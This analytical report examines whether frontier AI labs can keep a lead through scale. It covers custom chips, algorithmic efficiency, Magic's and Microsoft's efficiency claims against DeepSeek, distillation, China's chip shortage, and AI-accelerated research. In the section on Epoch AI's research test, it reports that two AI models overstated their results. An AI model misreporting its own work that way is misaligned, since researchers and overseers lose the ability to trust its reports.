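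A company that designs its own chips still depends on outside factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's GPUs, and it also makes Ironwood, as Peddie notes, and Maia 200, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026). Microsoft hoped eventually to secure capacity for over a million Maia 300 chips, but AskFuzz reports that component shortages and the talks with TSMC could limit the number. In a shortage, a company with its own design competes with Nvidia for production capacity rather than with Nvidia's other customers for GPUs. Both companies would also lose their supply if TSMC could not produce chips.

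A designer also has to guess what models will look like when the chip arrives. Until 2023 Google's main AI work was the recommendation systems behind search and advertising, which need less arithmetic for each piece of data they move than language models do. Google designed its fourth- and fifth-generation TPUs for that work, so they had far lower peak speeds than Nvidia's best chips when demand for language models took off. Google recovered over the next two generations. A company on its first or second chip may not have the money or patience to do the same. Jalapeño, with its emphasis on 4-bit arithmetic, is a bet that OpenAI will keep serving its models at that precision.

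### Nvidia's labs and Google's customers

Labs don't need custom chips to reach the frontier. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia systems, SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4 on them, and Microsoft used them for MAI-Base-2. Custom chips affect how much training a lab gets for its money, which matters more as runs grow.

Google has also chosen to supply its chips to Anthropic, which now uses them to compete with Gemini. On the estimates above, an outside customer pays about 25% more per Ironwood chip than Google does. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029.

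Google earns a profit on the TPUs it sells to other companies and can spread the design cost over more chips, and outside users help to improve its software. Refusing to sell to Anthropic would have given Gemini only limited protection, since Anthropic could have bought more Trainium chips or Nvidia GPUs at a somewhat higher cost. But Google has struggled to find enough power for all the TPUs it wants to install, partly because it can take up to three years to sign a contract with a new data-centre company. While power is short, a TPU that Google installs in its own data centres for Anthropic may take the place of one that could have trained Gemini.

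## Testing whether an advantage of scale lasts

Cheaper chips, cleaner data and a more reliable cluster let a lab train more on the same budget, but the resulting lead is worth little if a rival can soon reach the same result for less. To test whether a lead will last, an assessor can ask how much compute, money and time a follower needs to match the leader's model, and whether those amounts are falling. The amounts depend on whether the follower wants to match last year's model or this year's.

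### Old models get cheap, but the leader moves too

Developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, a gain researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models by prediction error and training compute, and estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency. Amodei's 2025 guess was about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues inferred about threefold a year from the prices of open models.

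At that pace, an old model soon costs very little to reproduce. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* calculates that OpenAI could pre-train a model as good as GPT-3 with 170 times less compute than GPT-3 needed. At the price per FLOP that the start-up Magic paid in 2026, that run would cost about $4,500.

Reaching the frontier doesn't get cheaper in the same way, because the leader uses the better methods too. Suppose a leader starts with 100 units of compute and a follower with 10. Both triple their compute every year, and both know the better methods, which triple what each unit achieves.

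| Year | Leader's run, in first-year units | Follower's run, in first-year units |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 |
| After one year | 900 | 90 |
| After two years | 8,100 | 810 |

After a year, the follower has almost matched the model the leader had at the start. But it still trails the leader's newest run by a factor of ten, and it stays about a year behind as long as both keep growing. A follower that can't add chips and relies on better methods alone needs a little over two years to match the leader's starting model.

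The follower can close the gap only if it knows something the leader doesn't, the leader stops using its extra chips well, or extra scale stops making much difference to customers.

### Magic's match with DeepSeek

In September 2026 Magic announced that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the best models whose parameters anyone can download, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. DeepSeek's run took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while Magic's took 1.6 × 10^23 and cost about $500,000. Magic then trained a model with ten times more compute, for about $4 million, and it beat every open base model Magic tested.

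The measure is bits per byte, a form of prediction error that allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. It is the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text, given its predictions, so lower is better. Magic tested on text held out of its own training data:

- private code, both its own and code it had bought from other start-ups
- recent research papers with few citations
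- worked solutions to private mathematics problems, which Moonshot's model Kimi K3 had written and Magic had checked for correct answers

Magic ran the tests itself. It also had Fireworks, a company that serves open models, check the rival models' scores with Fireworks' own software.

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro base | Magic, 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Magic, 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Magic's estimate of the compute saving |
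|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 times |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 times |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 times |

The saving depends on the text. Within research papers, it ranges from 21 times for mathematics to 120 times for computer science. Magic wants to build a model for coding and AI research, so it gave less weight to things like local news, sport and facts about notable people. A company that needs a general assistant couldn't count on the same saving.

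Small errors in the scores also matter a lot, because the curves are nearly flat at this scale. Ten times the compute lowered Magic's score on code only from 0.202 to 0.194, so an error of 0.002 in either company's score would change the estimated saving by a factor of about 1.8.

Part of the saving may also come from design. DeepSeek, like Microsoft, trained a compact model on a lot of text, about 675 tokens per active parameter, which takes more FLOP than necessary to reach a given error. Magic doesn't disclose its model's size or token count. If it trained a larger model on less text, serving the model to customers would take more compute, which would offset some of the saving.

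The 50-fold figure also excludes the earlier runs from which Magic learned the recipe. Its three previous generations of models, which began in late 2024, used about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in their main runs, two thirds as much as DeepSeek's run. DeepSeek had earlier runs too, so this comparison doesn't give a fair ratio between the two programmes. But Magic needed nearly two years and perhaps $16 million of main runs, at its current price per FLOP, before it could do the $500,000 run.

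Even so, a small start-up with that budget has pre-trained a base model that is better than those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia on the text it cares about. This is strong evidence that scale alone won't keep a lab ahead if it doesn't improve its training recipe.

### Microsoft's smaller claim

Microsoft used the same DeepSeek model for comparison. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, reports that by the company's figures, MAI-Base-2 was 4 to 12 times as efficient in pre-training FLOP as DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model. Suleyman told staff that his model needed a twelfth of DeepSeek's compute, which matches the top of that range, though according to 凤凰网 he didn't specify which DeepSeek model he meant.

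MAI-Base-2 used an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about two and a half times the compute of DeepSeek's actual run. Microsoft's efficiency claim therefore makes sense only as a comparison of scaling curves, in which DeepSeek's recipe would have needed 4 to 12 times Microsoft's compute, or roughly 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, to reach the same prediction error. Microsoft AI calculates efficiency gains this way in its report on the previous model. It ran the tests itself and, according to Ehsan, published no benchmarks with the announcement.

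Together, the two claims imply that Magic's recipe is between 4 and 12 times as efficient as Microsoft's, which would be remarkable for so small a company. Magic also estimates that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are only 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Moonshot's older Kimi K2, but that its own recipe is 31 to 58 times as efficient, depending on the text. Gains of a few-fold are evidently normal at big labs. Some of the difference probably comes from Magic's choice of text and the undisclosed shape of its model, so Microsoft's range is a better guide to what a general-purpose follower could save.

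Microsoft's comparison with OpenAI gives more information about how long a lead lasts. Microsoft's model finished training in September and scored about the same as the base model behind GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had by about March. Microsoft was therefore roughly six months behind, with a run that cost perhaps $50 million. But by November, OpenAI's newest base models were already better than both.

### An equal base model can make a weaker product

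Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that prediction error is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

Magic gave its models a short course of reinforcement learning and tested them on 400 private competition math problems. The model that had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model solved 31%, while the finished V4 Pro solved 65%. The finished model presumably had far more reinforcement learning, so the gap may mostly reflect spending, but a follower would still have to match that spending.

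Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is an even clearer case. Its base model was better than DeepSeek's at predicting mathematical reasoning (0.619 against 0.678, where lower is better) and about equal on code, but the finished Nemotron solved only 27% of the problems. Magic suspects that weak post-training is the reason.

The same test also shows the benefit of scale. Magic's larger model, pre-trained with ten times the compute, solved 72% of the problems after the same kind of short training, more than twice as many as the smaller model. Its prediction error was only 4% to 9% lower, so a small gap in prediction error can matter a great deal in use.

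*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) measures how much progress comes from outside pre-training. Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their release dates and the prediction error of their base models. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. When base models were equally good, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their progress came without any improvement in the base model. By that trend, a follower with an equal base model but year-old post-training would be about six months behind.

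Prediction error and capability can also diverge at the frontier. OpenAI's prediction error has fallen much faster since early 2026, but broad capability indexes show no similar acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem.

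### How followers learn cheaply

Most of a lab's research compute goes into finding out what works rather than into final runs. A follower that learns the answers from someone else can skip much of that work. Denain and Wu list several ways this happens. Sometimes it's enough to know that something is possible. A follower can also read published papers, hear rumours, hire a rival's engineers, study how a rival's model behaves to work out how it was built, or train on that model's outputs.

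Labs believe that information leaks. When the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Distillation is the most disputed method. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that, according to an unnamed American official, Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among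 several. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

The amounts of data involved make it more plausible that distillation is one factor among several. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro. At $50 per million tokens, those 26 billion would cost only $1.3 million. Such data can teach a model what a good answer looks like, which is very useful in post-training, but it can't replace a base model.

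Distillation isn't essential for catching up. Microsoft AI built MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling other companies' models, and it still matched models of a similar size on reasoning and coding. A lab that relies on distillation is unlikely to take the lead that way, because it needs a better model to learn from.

If followers can skip experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than the leaders do. Denain and Wu tested this with figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, as predicted, but Z.ai's was about the same. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide. The test would be weak even with more companies, because a follower could use the compute it saves for its own experiments.

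Reasoning models provide a better historical test, if the blogger nostalgebraist's reading of the benchmark record is correct. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. On this reading, OpenAI's lead in a very important method lasted about a year against a well-funded rival.

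### What a shortage of chips does to a follower

The best open models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the strongest public models, although their makers have access to the same papers. Ivanov's figures suggest that the gap is growing slowly, since the best open models gained 13.3 points a year on the ECI, while Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier is 16.6. At those rates, open models fall about another two and a half months behind every year. On Magic's mathematics test, models from American companies got the four highest scores, from 83% to 100%, and Kimi K3 came next with 75%.

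China has plenty of electricity, but its AI labs are short of chips. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A training run that took a month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months there.

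Chinese labs have made up for some of this by renting Nvidia chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute.

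Doubling the interval between releases from six months to twelve would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six. That would be a serious setback for a company only some months behind, but it wouldn't put Moonshot out of the competition. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips were handling substantial traffic for one of its smaller models. That frees other chips for training, although new chips are much easier to use for serving models than for training them.

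Better methods don't remove this disadvantage. When DeepSeek publishes a technique that saves compute, every American lab can apply it to a bigger cluster.

Compute also helps a lab discover the methods, because it allows more experiments. Magic, for instance, tests each change on a scaling ladder of three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and every few weeks trains a model at a tenth of full size. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that some methods work only at scales nobody has reached yet, in which case the labs with the largest runs would find them first.

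### Whether AI research makes a lead grow

A lead could also grow on its own if better AI speeds up AI research, an idea central to the plan in Anthropic's prospectus. Davidson breaks the process into three steps, in which a more capable model does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces a more capable model. If each round is productive enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips, and whoever starts first gets further ahead.

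METR's assessment is the best evidence that the process has begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR staff are confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

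That makes it harder to believe that research labour is useless without more chips. But as Davidson says, compute could still limit the speed-up later, once progress reaches several times today's pace. If it does, the process will mostly favour the labs with the most chips.

Other explanations would mean there is less to compound. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the one-off gain from reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) similarly attributes OpenAI's falling prediction error to two years of ordinary human research arriving at once in the base model code-named Spud, combined with chips that OpenAI hadn't yet used for pre-training. Even if gw is right, scale mattered, because OpenAI could neglect pre-training for two years and then recover within months.

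Tests of AI on research tasks support a limited version of the compounding argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

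Epoch AI set models a harder task in October, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the method did better, though neither fully solved the task.

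These findings are compatible. AI now does a large share of routine research work, which probably makes experiments quicker to run, but in Epoch AI's test it was poor at inventing a better recipe. Both skills have been improving quickly, so the October results may already be out of date. The models also did better when they knew the answer. If that holds generally, AI agents may currently be more useful to followers copying a known method than to leaders looking for a new one.

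Whether the lead grows therefore depends on how much of the speed-up followers get. Suppose a follower starts six months behind, and progress then continues for a year at various multiples of the old pace.

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to cover that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 months |
| 1.4 | 1 | 10.8 | 10.8 months |
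| 2 | 1 | 18 | 18 months |
| 2 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 months |

If only the leader speeds up, its lead triples in a year. If the follower gets most of the benefit, the capability gap grows, but the follower needs slightly less time to cover it than at the start.

At the moment, followers can get much of the benefit by paying for the leaders' public models. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $530,000 over 220 working days. A team of ten could match that usage per person for $5.3 million a year, about a third more than the $4 million Magic paid for its latest full-scale run. But followers can't rent the stronger models that leading labs keep to themselves. If Anthropic and OpenAI decide to keep future frontier models internal, as some of their staff have discussed, followers won't be able to use those models for research or distil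 them.
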